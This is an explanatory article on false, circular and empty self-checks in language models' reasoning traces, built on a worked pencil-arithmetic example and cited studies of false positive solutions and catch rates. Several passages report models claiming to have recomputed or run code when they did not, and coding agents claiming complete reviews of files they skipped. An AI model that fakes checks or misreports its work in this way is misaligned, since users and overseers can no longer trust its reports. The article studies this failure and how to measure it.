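# False and empty self-checks in the reasoning of language models

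## What is a self-check in a reasoning trace, and when is it false or empty?

A self-check is a passage in which a language model says that it is testing a result it has already stated. Current models write long working before they answer, with many such passages, such as "wait, let me verify", a repeated multiplication, or a tick after an equation. Some of these passages do test the result. Others contain a new error, rely on the number they are supposed to test, or give a verdict without a test. Bad checks are easy to mistake for good ones because the wording is often much the same.

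### Tokens, traces and rewards

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It processes all the text so far, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Its own earlier words are therefore part of its input. A wrong number, once written, feeds into the later steps in the same way as a right one, and so does a claim that the number is correct.

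A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through the model therefore cannot carry out an open-ended search, in which each step depends on the last and the stopping point depends on what the search finds. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because the model can record a partial result, read it back and continue. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

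A reasoning-trained model is one whose developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company rewarded an early version of its model for correct final answers and for putting the right markers around its working, but put no constraint on the reasoning itself. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the scoring simply as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an outcome reward. Under such a reward, a trace with a careful check and one with a sham check score the same if both end in the right answer. During this training, the model's traces grew longer,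 and it reconsidered its work more often. In one trace, it stops in the middle of an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the beginning.

What counts as a self-check in a reasoning trace is partly a matter of convention. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, sorted 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's answers to school mathematics problems into seven kinds, one of which is "Verify". Typical phrases are "Let me double-check" and "Plugging it back in". Their annotation guide excludes paragraphs that merely state the final answer, but it also lists "Therefore, the answer is correct" among the marks of a verifying sentence. The label therefore identifies talk of checking, whether or not any checking took place. The category's boundaries are also unclear. GPT-4.1, the best of the automatic labellers they tried, had most trouble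 telling checking apart from analysis and ordinary calculation.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a narrower distinction that is more useful here, between a "rethink", where the model changes its strategy, and a "recheck", where it tests something it has already derived. Only a recheck is a self-check in the sense used here. The paper also classifies checks by their outcome. A confirmatory check leaves the result unchanged, while a corrective check replaces a wrong result with a right one. These terms don't describe the quality of a check, since a good check of a right result ought to be confirmatory.

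*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) annotates a trace in which the model is asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model quickly gets 3, then goes over the problem twice more, repeating the same arithmetic each time: it halves 2 to get 1, then adds 2 and 1 to get 3. In between, it asks whether "half that much" could refer to something other than the blue fibre, which is a fair question about the wording. Marjanović and colleagues call this kind of repetition "rumination".

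### One slip and several ways of checking it

The ways a check can fail are easiest to see on a single problem. A school has 17 boxes of 23 pencils each and gives away 40 pencils. How many are left? The correct answer is 17×23−40=391−40=351. Suppose that in its trace, the model splits 23 into 20 and 3, correctly finds 17×20=340, but then writes 17×3=41 instead of 51. This makes the total 381 and gives a candidate answer, meaning the answer reached so far in the trace, of 341.

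The trace might continue: "Let me verify. 17×3=41, and 340+41=381. Good." This is a *wrong check*, one that reports success although its own working contains an error. The addition is correct, but 17×3 is 51, and the check has repeated the original mistake. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had a model retry questions about medical images that it had answered wrongly, without seeing its earlier answers. In 79.0% of cases the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. The figure comes from small models reading medical images, so it does not carry over to arithmetic, but there is reason to expect some repeated errors elsewhere, because whatever caused the mistake is still present on the second attempt.

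Repeating the same work can sometimes help, though. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), mathematical agents (language models that can call software tools) received corrupted tool results. One agent asked for the value of 2x²−2 at x=3 and got back 88/5. It repeated the same substitution, got 16, and submitted that answer. Repetition worked because the error came from one corrupted reply and did not recur.

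Another continuation is "341+40=381, which matches." The sum is true, but it is a *circular check* because it assumes the result it is meant to test. Adding back the 40 undoes the subtraction and returns whatever product the trace started from, so it would also have matched if the trace had started from 5,000. The check can still catch an error in the subtraction. If the trace had written 381−40=331, adding back the 40 would have given 371 instead of 381. A check is therefore circular with respect to a particular error, and the same line can be a sound test of something else.

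Circular checks also occur in working systems. *FinVeriQA* (2026) reports an experiment on financial questions that corrupted the figures in the source passages. A check against those same passages flagged only 35% of the answers, because the passages contained the same wrong figures. When every passage was corrupted, 65% of answers were wrong and unflagged under that check, compared with 23% under a check against an independent source.

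The shared part can be much harder to spot than a shared passage. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two computations over a satellite catalogue. They were written in different programming languages and used different data structures, and they agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong because both computations had imported the same list of constants, which was based on a misreading of the catalogue's status codes.

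Or the trace may contain only "17×23=381 ✓". This is an *unexecuted check* if the model reports the verdict without having done the testing it claims. Unlike the wrong check, it contains no working in which to find a mistake.

A *weak check* is better than a false or empty one, but it can still miss the error. For example, a model gets 381 for a product that is actually 391, then writes, "7×3=21, so the product must end in 1, and 381 does." The statement is correct, the model has done the work, and the work bears on the product. But the error is in the tens digit, so a test of the last digit can't detect it.

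Finally, the model may report in its trace that it did something outside the text, such as "I ran this in Python and got 381." A correct run would have printed 391, so the model either ran some other calculation or ran nothing. If it ran nothing, this is also an unexecuted check, but an outsider can confirm that, because a real run leaves a record in the system that carried it out. Models also make such claims about tasks other than arithmetic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

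Two other checks would have caught the slip. One is to split 17 instead of 23: 10×23=230, 7×23=161, and 230+161=391, not 381. This method doesn't compute 17×3, so it can't repeat the slip. *When Tools Lie* calls a test by a different method a cross-check and gives an example. An agent had to solve x²−11x+24=0, and its tool returned only the root 8. The agent wrote that a quadratic typically has two solutions, factored the expression into (x−3)(x−8), substituted both roots and submitted 3 and 8.

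The model could also check its answer to 17×23 by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until one digit remains. 17 gives 8 and 23 gives 5. Their product is 40, which gives 4, so the correct answer must also give 4. The digits of 381 add up to 12 and then to 3, so 381 is wrong. Those of 391 add up to 13 and then to 4. The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. It does not supply the right product, and it misses any error that is a multiple of nine. For example, it would not catch the error if the model swapped the last two digits of 391 and wrote 319.

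### Discriminating power

What separates the sound checks from the others is how differently they behave when the result is right and when it is wrong. The discriminating power of a check is the ratio

P(pass | right) ÷ P(pass | wrong),

that is, the probability that the check passes if the result is right, divided by the probability that it passes if the result is wrong. A value of 1 means that a pass carries no information. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the result is right by exactly this ratio. If the odds were 4 to 1 beforehand and the check has a power of 10, they are 40 to 1 after a pass. If it has a power of 1 they are still 4 to 1, and they stay there however many ticks the trace adds.

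The table below compares the checks on the pencil problem, assuming that a correct product always passes. The middle column shows how well each check detects the error of writing 381 instead of 391. The last column shows how well it detects a wrong three-digit product picked at random.

| Check | Power against the slip 381 | Power against a random wrong product |
|---|---|---|
| Tick with no work behind it | 1 | 1 |
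| Circular: adding the 40 back | 1 | 1 |
| Same method again | 1 ÷ the chance that the slip recurs | depends on how the error arose |
| Last digit | 1 | about 10 |
| Casting out nines | no upper limit | about 9 |
| Different split: 230+161 | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| "I ran this in Python" | 1 if there was no run, very large if there was | the same |

"No upper limit" assumes the model does the check correctly. If one in fifty wrong products passed because of a new mistake in the check, the power could not exceed 50, however good the method.

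The row for the last digit shows that a check's discriminating power depends on the kind of error. Checking the last digit is slightly better than casting out nines against random errors, because only about one wrong number in ten shares the correct last digit, but it cannot catch a slip in the tens. People and models do not make random errors, so a check needs to be sensitive to the mistakes that the solver is likely to make.

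Extra checks add little if they are likely to miss the same errors. Three checks with a power of 10 each would have a combined power of 1,000 if wrong results slipped past each of them independently. Working out 2+1 by the same route three times has much less power than that, because an error that survived the first pass will probably survive the others. The two computations in the satellite catalogue had the same problem, though they looked far more independent.

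Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. They located the first complete solution in each run, replayed the run up to that point, graded the solution with the benchmark's official test, and compared the grade with the outcome of the agent's own checking. On average, 90.25% of right solutions passed the agent's check. The check detected 61.43% of the wrong ones, so a little under 39% of those also passed. The ratio of these two pass rates, the discriminating power, is about 2.3.

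A check with a power of 2.3 provides some evidence, but not much. If three first solutions in ten are right, the odds that a solution is right are 3 to 7, and a pass raises them to about even. Luo and colleagues observed a similar result, with 51.52% of the solutions that passed being right. Failures were much more informative, since the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time when a check reported an error. These agents could run programs and inspect the output, which a model checking a sum in plain text cannot do, so we should not assume that 2.3 is typical of written self-checks.

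The six models that Jin and colleagues tested did worse. When asked in a fresh context whether their own answers were correct, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Even if they had accepted every right answer, the power of these checks could not have been above 1.4. All six models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model.

We can't judge a check by how often it passes correct results unless we also know how often it passes wrong ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for grading solutions to hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the label "Correct" overwhelmingly often, so it did well on the solutions that were correct. A grader that labeled every solution "Correct" would score 100% on those solutions without catching a single error in the others.

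Careful mathematicians do this on purpose. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of joint mathematical work by a human and an AI system, describes pairing any computation that might succeed for the wrong reason with a variant that should fail. If the variant also passes, the test does not check what it seemed to check. The work also began by applying each new piece of machinery to a problem already solved, which exposed a defective library routine and a sign error. The same method is easy to apply to the pencil problem, where 401 also passes the last-digit test although it is plainly not the product either.

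### Four questions about any check

People tend to confuse four questions about a self-check: whether the checking statement is true, whether the model actually did the checking, whether that checking could have exposed the error, and whether it influenced the answer.

Whether a check's statements are true is the easiest question to settle and the least informative. "17×23=391 ✓" is true whether or not the model multiplied. "341+40=381" is also true, and the model did add the numbers, but that addition could not have exposed an error in the product. The wrong check contains a false statement, but the model did some work, and that work could have exposed the error if the model had got 17×3 right the second time. Someone who marked each line of a trace true or false would fault the wrong check and pass both the circular check and a correct but empty tick.

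Whether a self-check affects the answer is a separate question from whether it is false or empty. A trace could correctly work out 230+161=391 and still give 341 as the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. The researchers altered the numbers in the earlier part of a trace, left a correct self-check after them, and asked the model for its answer. In one example the model followed the self-check and recovered the right answer, but in another it ignored the self-check and got the answer wrong. They call a step decorative if it has almost no effect on the answer, so a self-check can be decorative even when its arithmetic is correct. An empty self-check can also affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input like any other text. It may lead the model to stop examining 381 and move on.

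An answer that never changes is ambiguous evidence of whether the model really checked it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 cases in which a model kept writing steps after it had settled on an answer, and the answer never changed. The paper rejects the possibility that the model was genuinely verifying its answers, on the grounds that genuine verification would have led to a revision at least sometimes. This argument has force if a fair number of the settled answers were wrong, but even a perfect check would have left correct answers unchanged.

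Of the four questions, whether the model did the work is the hardest to answer from the text, because a model can compute things it does not write down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 with no written steps, one path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. A bare "17×23=391 ✓" may likewise follow a real multiplication that the model did not write out. Missing work is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model did not carry out the check.

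The strength of the evidence depends on how much work the claimed check would take. A model might be able to do a two-digit multiplication within the computation behind a few tokens. If Nwadike and colleagues are right about what a single pass can do, a long chain of dependent steps will not fit, so a trace is far more suspect when the model claims to have gone through hundreds of such steps but shows none of them. Anthropic also found that when Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers could find no sign of inside the model.

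Without such tools, an observer often can't tell whether a model has done the check it claims. The forum post *Have others observed models claiming verification or rechecking* describes a model that gave the wrong mean for five numbers. Asked to recheck, the model replied that it had done so and that the figure was correct. The error came out only when the poster asked to see the steps. The post concludes that the model had not recomputed the mean. That may well be true, but a model that silently recomputed it and made the same mistake would have sent the same reply.

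## How can a false check make a faulty solution with a right answer look sound?

Suppose the model solving the pencil problem makes two slips this time. Its trace reads "17×20=350, 17×3=41, total 391. Verify: 17×23=391 ✓". The first product should be 340 and the second 51, so one is 10 too high and the other 10 too low. The errors cancel, so the ticked equation is true. The model then subtracts the 40 pencils and answers 351, which is correct.

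This is a *false positive solution*, one with a right final answer but invalid reasoning. A grader that checks only the final answer gives it full marks because 351 matches the answer key, as an outcome reward would.

A reader who looks only at the answer and the tick will also miss the errors. A suspicious reader may miss them too, because the obvious test is to enter 17×23 into a calculator, and the result, 391, matches the solution's answer. The errors are in the two products before it, which the tick gives the reader a reason to skip. Redoing those two lines would have exposed both.

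### Checking the answer and checking the method

The calculator tests only the answer, so it misses a faulty method when the errors cancel and the answer comes out right. Redoing the two products can find the fault because it tests the method. For most sums the difference hardly matters, since a wrong method nearly always gives a wrong answer, which either test will catch.

Even a very good check of the answer can't expose a faulty derivation when the answer is right. Splitting 17 instead of 23 can expose a wrong product, but this product is right, so the check passes whether or not the derivation is sound, and its discriminating power against a faulty derivation is 1. Casting out nines also passes 391, but it exposes the error if the model applies it to the separate steps. In 17 × 20 = 350, the factors reduce to 8 and 2, and their product, 16, reduces to 7, but 350 reduces to 8.

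Someone who only wants to know how many pencils are left may not care about the error in the working, but it matters when anyone reuses that working. If the school then orders 17 boxes of 20, a model that reuses 350 from its own trace will get the order's total wrong, because there is no second error to cancel out the first.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give a real example of a faulty method that reached the right answer. A point goes through the same process six times: reflect it in the x-axis, move it up by 2, then reflect it in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model undid the process only twice, because it counted each of the three steps as a full round. It still got the right starting point, (−7, −1), because applying this process twice returns any point to its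 original position. The model never mentioned this property in its solution. With almost any other process, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

### Verification passages in real solutions

The tick on the pencil problem is invented, but published solutions also contain passages that make faulty reasoning look sound. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of competition mathematics, includes one. The polynomial x⁵−10x³+ax²+bx+c has five real roots, and the task is to find the largest possible value of the largest root, m. The model assumed that the other four roots are equal, which gives m=4. That is the right answer, but the assumption needs a proof, because another arrangement of the roots might allow a larger m.

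Two passages labelled as verification follow. The first confirms that the roots 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 satisfy the conditions, which shows that 4 is possible but not that 4.2 is impossible. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but this only proves that m ≤ √20, or about 4.47. It then states that "discriminant analysis" rules out anything above 4. The solution contains no such analysis, so this looks like an unexecuted check in place of the step the proof is missing.

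The missing proof takes one line. The squares of the five roots add up to 20 and the four roots other than m add up to −m, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives m² ≤ 4(20−m²), and therefore m ≤ 4. The model named the right theorem but didn't apply it properly. A reader who skims the solution sees a well-known theorem, two checks and the correct answer.

In an example from Mang and colleagues, a model has to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a given equation. After two failed guesses, it proposes the right pair, f(n)=n and g(n)=1, without deriving it, and tests it only at n=1. Under the heading "Verify the solution", it then tries to show that no other pair works. It wrongly treats f²(n), which here means applying f twice, as the square of n, and gets n²+1=n+1. It writes that this is not true for all n and concludes that its pair is the only solution.

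If that working were correct, it would show that the pair doesn't satisfy the equation. The model still output a verdict of success, so the verdict wasn't based on the result of the test. Without the misreading, the line would have been n+1=n+1, which confirms that the pair satisfies the equation but doesn't show whether other pairs do.

Sometimes the check is the only faulty part. In another problem from Guo and colleagues, a spy station picks each week's password at random from the three it did not use the week before, out of four. If it uses password A in week 1, what is the probability that it uses A in week 7? The model worked forward week by week and correctly got 61/243. It then offered to verify the result with a general formula:

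P(n) = 1/4 + 9/4 × (−1/3)ⁿ

The plus sign before 9/4 should be a minus. When the model put in n=7, it also dropped the minus sign from (−1/3)⁷, and the two sign errors cancelled to give 61/243 again. Trying the formula on week 1, where the answer is known to be 1, would have given a probability of −1/2.

The same thing happened when Mang and colleagues gave the reflection problem to a version of the model trained with a reward for its reasoning. This version found that applying the process twice changes nothing, and its derivation was sound. It then checked the answer by running the process forward six times, but wrote (7, 1) for the third point instead of (7, 3). The next point should then have been (−7, 1), but the model wrote (−7, −1), the value it would have reached without the first error, and went on to confirm its answer. Mang and colleagues point out only the first error. The second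 is more revealing because the check would have failed without it. The model may have written the value that fit its answer, although a second random slip could have looked the same.

### What a tick should do to a reader's confidence

These numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose that out of 1,000 solutions with right answers, 700 are valid and 300 are not. A real check of the method passes 98% of the valid solutions and 20% of the invalid ones. It therefore passes 686 valid solutions and 60 invalid ones, so about 92% of the solutions it passes are valid. A tick from this check should raise a reader's confidence in the reasoning from 70% to about 92%.

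If the check always passes, all 1,000 solutions get a tick and 700 of them are valid, so confidence in a ticked solution should stay at 70%. A reader who mistakes the tick for the result of a real check will believe that 8% of the ticked solutions are faulty, when 30% are.

The check that always passes could be a genuine and perfectly accurate check of the *answer*, because all 1,000 solutions have right answers. Such a check would help a reader who didn't yet know whether the answer was right, but it wouldn't show which solutions used valid reasoning.

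A reader will probably see a mixture of real and automatic ticks. If half the solutions get the real check and the other half get an automatic tick, 873 solutions carry a tick and 693 of those, or about 79%, are valid. When the reader can't tell the two kinds apart, the automatic ticks make the real ones weaker evidence that a solution is valid.

### How common false positive solutions are

The 70% in that example is plausible. Guo and colleagues collected solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers from two reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Graduate students with experience of mathematical competitions judged the reasoning in three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 58 of those 117 solutions (49.6%) were soundly reasoned.

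Guo and colleagues counted a solution as unsound if it contained a single invalid step. This strict standard made the password solution flawed, even though its week-by-week calculation was correct. The solutions averaged only about five steps, so they seem to be the write-ups that follow the models' long working. The working, where most self-checks occur, could be better or worse than the write-ups.

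Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with an outcome reward. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics looked for flaws in four solutions to each of 170 questions from four problem sets. They judged about 38% of the outcome-trained model's right answers to be false positives, compared with about a third for the version trained to reason more carefully.

The share depends heavily on the problems. The table below gives the human verdicts from both studies, with the two versions of Qwen3-4B combined.

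| Study | Problems | Right answers judged | Share with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | MATH500 (school competitions) | 316 | 14% |
| Mang and colleagues | AIME 2024 (harder US competition) | 71 | 41% |
| Mang and colleagues | AMC 2023 (US competition) | 236 | 45% |
| Mang and colleagues | OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |
| Guo and colleagues | Olympiad problems from an online forum | 52 | 42% |
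| Guo and colleagues | Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 46% |
| Guo and colleagues | International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 100% |

On the forum problems in Guo and colleagues' paper, 42% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of solutions with flaws, but its table gives that figure as the share of right answers with sound reasoning, and the counts agree with the table.

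*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can avoid false positives, which are right answers reached by faulty reasoning, by making many attempts and picking the best, a practice known as inference scaling. Human annotators checked the chosen solutions step by step for six open models from the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math families. The share of right answers rose with the number of attempts, but the gap between right answers and soundly reasoned ones did not close. False positives were more frequent on harder problems. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had higher false positive rates than the specialised mathematical ones, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

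The gap was especially wide on pass@N, a popular measure that counts a problem as solved if any one of N attempts gives the right answer. This makes sense, since every extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues observed the same thing on a larger scale. Their outcome-trained model made 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but only 26.7% of the problems had a right answer backed by reasoning that an automatic judge accepted. The judge rejected about one in six of the solutions that humans considered sound, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

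All of these models are old by now. Wang and colleagues included no models that write long reasoning traces. The newest figures in the three studies come from Mang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Between 14% (GPT-5) and 48% (o4-mini) of each model's right answers were false positives. But these rates don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because the test used only 32 questions, and the researchers had picked ones where their small model's solution was flawed every time it got the right answer. The annotators also noted that o4-mini wrote so little that its reasoning was hard to judge.

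### Where a false check goes in the statistics

None of the three studies counts false checks separately. Each sorts its faulty solutions, or the errors in them, by type. Mang and colleagues have the most detailed scheme, with counts for the outcome-trained model:

- *Neglected operational preconditions* (34): the model divides by x, for instance, without ruling out x=0, and gets away with it.
- *Numerical coincidence* (22): an invalid method produces the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4.
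- *Inductive overgeneralization* (21): the model tests a few cases and asserts a general rule, which happens to be true.
- *Miracle steps* (21): after confused or invalid working, the right result suddenly appears.
- *Unverified assumptions* (18): the model assumes, say, that a triangle is equilateral, and the assumption fits the case in question.
- *Outcome irrelevance* (15): the working contains errors that do not affect the final answer.

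The two cancelling products in the pencil problem would belong to the last type, since the researchers' instructions list errors that cancel as an example of it. So would many wrong checks of right answers, because they come after the answer and don't change it. But the type also covers ordinary slips that have nothing to do with checking, so 15 out of 131 is not an estimate of how common false checks are. In a larger automatic count, cases of this type rose from 67 to 118 when the researchers rewarded the model for its reasoning. They attribute the rise to the longer working, which leaves more room for small mistakes, and give the faulty check on the reflection problem as an example.

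Wang and colleagues sort errors into four types: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors. They allowed annotators to ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, so their figures probably leave out many false checks. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, logical fallacies account for 59.8% of the flawed solutions and guessing for 34.1%. Circular reasoning is a separate type, but it covers any argument that assumes its conclusion, whether or not the argument is part of a check.

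Miracle steps suggest how a model can confirm an answer that it never derived. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for other types of false positive. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers from its training data, though they stress that this is only a correlation. If a model can produce 391 without deriving it, it can write "17×23=391 ✓" regardless of the working above.

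### Can readers and judges see through it?

A careful grader can find most of these faults when instructed to look for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Mang and colleagues used as their automatic judge, missed only 9 of the 304 false positives that humans had identified, although it also rejected 93 of 555 sound solutions. Weaker judges do much worse. Guo and colleagues scored judges from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines how many flawed solutions they find with how many of the solutions they flag are actually flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83 and QwQ-32B got 53. QwQ-32B's score rose to 74 when it judged one step at a time with a list of common faults. Statements in a trace about its own progress can also sway model judges.

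People usually read a model's working for a different reason: they don't know whether the answer is right and want help deciding. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure how much help they get, and call this quality error verifiability. A rater first judges an answer without any working. A rater then judges it again with the justification, meaning the explanation that the model shows to the user (hidden reasoning doesn't count). The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the average of the raters' accuracy in the four groups when they have the justification:

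verifiability = ¼ × (accuracy on right answers first accepted + on right answers first rejected + on wrong answers first accepted + on wrong answers first rejected)

Because the four groups have equal weight, a rater who accepts everything gets 1 in two groups and 0 in the other two, which averages to 0.5 no matter how often the model is right. Random guessing also scores 0.5.

Three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) acted as raters. Zhu and colleagues used their verdicts to compare seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1-8B got 77.9% of answers right and had a verifiability of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9% right and had a verifiability of 0.569. The difference came from the wrong answers. Among those that looked right without the justification,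 raters who saw it caught 60% of Llama's but only 7% of DeepSeek's.

This fits the idea that better models write more convincing justifications for their mistakes, but the evidence is thin. The researchers sampled 200 questions from each set, so a model that gets 95.9% right leaves about eight wrong answers to study, and those are likely to be unusually hard to judge. On the harder MATH500 problems, Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% right, yet it had the highest verifiability of all seven models, at 0.833.

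Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They conclude that post-training does not consistently improve verifiability, but their detailed figures support a narrower claim, that progress stalled after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers. The finished models still scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the raw ones on all four reported sets of questions. On GSM8K, one of the models, Tulu 3.1-8B, rose from 0.737 to 0.854 in the first stage, then fell to 0.823 when its developers trained it on preferences between pairs of answers. Over the whole process, raters given its justifications got much better at accepting its right answers and slightly worse at catching its wrong ones.

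Zhu and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a justification did little good. They had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or more concisely, and on GSM8K all three lowered verifiability for every model they tried. Verifiability rose on both sets of mathematics problems when the rewriting model first compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This comparison adds information that the original justification lacked. Because a tick with no work behind it adds no information, it is probably no more useful than a change of style, though the researchers did not test ticks.

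Their measure also concerns wrong answers, so it does not directly address false positive solutions. If a rater accepts the pencil solution with its two cancelling errors, the measure counts this as a success because 351 is right.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a small study with people. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test judged answers to MATH500 problems, half of them with the model's justification and half without. They had about three minutes for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition, too few to show that the justifications did harm. The justifications also gave no visible help to these readers, who were capable of working on the problems themselves. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in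 which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right.

None of these four papers isolates the effect of a false tick on human readers. An experiment could do this by showing people the same faulty solution with and without the tick and asking whether they trust the reasoning. Seeing "17×23=391 ✓" plausibly makes a reader less likely to recheck 17×20=350, but how much less likely is unknown.

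## How often do self-checks in reasoning traces find an error?

Self-checks seldom find an error, if we count every passage that looks like a check. Researchers who have examined thousands of traces report that around nine in ten checks leave the result unchanged. Most of the results that models check are already right, and even a perfect check would not change those, so this figure doesn't show that most checks are empty. A more useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong results that checking corrects. Few studies of traces report it, though some of their tables allow a rough estimate.

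### Checks after the first full answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what models do when they keep reasoning after reaching an answer. They collected traces from eight open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four had been trained with reinforcement learning, and four had mostly learned by imitating the traces of stronger models. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems, with 32 traces for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, four for each of 83 AMC problems, and one for each of 675 problems from OlympiadBench and 500 from MATH500. More than half of the traces come from the 60 hard AIME problems.

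A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, read every trace line by line and marked as a candidate answer each line that answered the whole question or was one trivial step away from answering it. It did not have to solve the problem. A rule-based program then compared the candidates with the answer key. People reviewed 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them.

Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and sort reflections by what happened to the answer. On the pencil problem, where the right answer is 351, the five types would look like this:

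| Change | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 351, then 351 | confirmatory |
| Wrong, stays the same | 341, then 341 | confirmatory |
| Wrong, becomes right | 341, then 351 | corrective |
| Wrong, becomes a different wrong answer | 341, then 331 | none |
| Right, becomes wrong | 351, then 341 | none |

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and the share that corrected an error was mostly below 2%. Final answers were right only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than first answers, depending on the model, although the text after the first answer made up 15% to 41% of the tokens, going by the averages in the paper's tables.

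The models also tended to check more on easier problems. Magistral-Small, for example, stated an answer 9.3 times per trace on MATH500 and 3.9 times on the harder AIME 2024. This pattern holds for only six of the eight models, though Kang and colleagues present it as general. The other two, the smallest DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b, gave slightly fewer candidate answers on MATH500 than on AIME 2024.

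The 90% is a share of the gaps between stated answers, and some of those gaps contain no check. The instructions required gpt-oss-120b to record a candidate answer every time it appeared, including restatements. If a trace contains "so 351 pencils are left" and then "therefore, the answer is 351", the second line counts as a confirmatory reflection, even though nothing resembling a check comes between them.

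### Checks inside the working

Long and colleagues counted checks throughout the trace, including checks of intermediate results. They split the traces of four open models into steps at line breaks. GPT-5 then picked out the steps in which the model comments on its own reasoning, often a third or more of the total, and divided them into rechecks and rethinks, in which the model changes its strategy. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of the steps GPT-5 picked out. About 85% to 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result, on both easy and hard problems.

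A human expert independently labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps and found 518 rethinks, 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so 11% of the rechecks were corrective. GPT-5's labels matched the expert's on 88.7% of the steps and gave nearly the same corrective share.

Under GPT-5's labelling instructions, "confirmatory" covers checks that confirm a right result, miss a real error, test the wrong thing or introduce a new error. The instructions also require GPT-5 to decide whether the earlier result was wrong before it picks a label. With one more label, the study would have produced a catch rate, the share of real errors that self-checks find.

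The share probably also depends on what counts as one check. For another part of the paper, Long and colleagues had GPT-5 find the sentences that begin a recheck and judge the whole passage around each one. Of the roughly 10,000 resulting passages, about 30% had found or corrected an error, against 5% to 15% in the count by steps. Part of the gap may come from the choice of problems, which differed, and from the researchers' removal of passages that GPT-5 couldn't judge. But a check that runs over five steps and finds the error in the last one is a single corrective passage, while the count by steps may treat it as four confirmatory checks and one corrective one.

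Models seem to do most of their checking before they reach a full answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 traces into graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it uses, tests or contradicts. Google's Gemini models did most of the labelling. Reasoning-trained models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and final answers 6.1 times. If these numbers are typical, counting checks only from the first full answer onward misses about three quarters of them.

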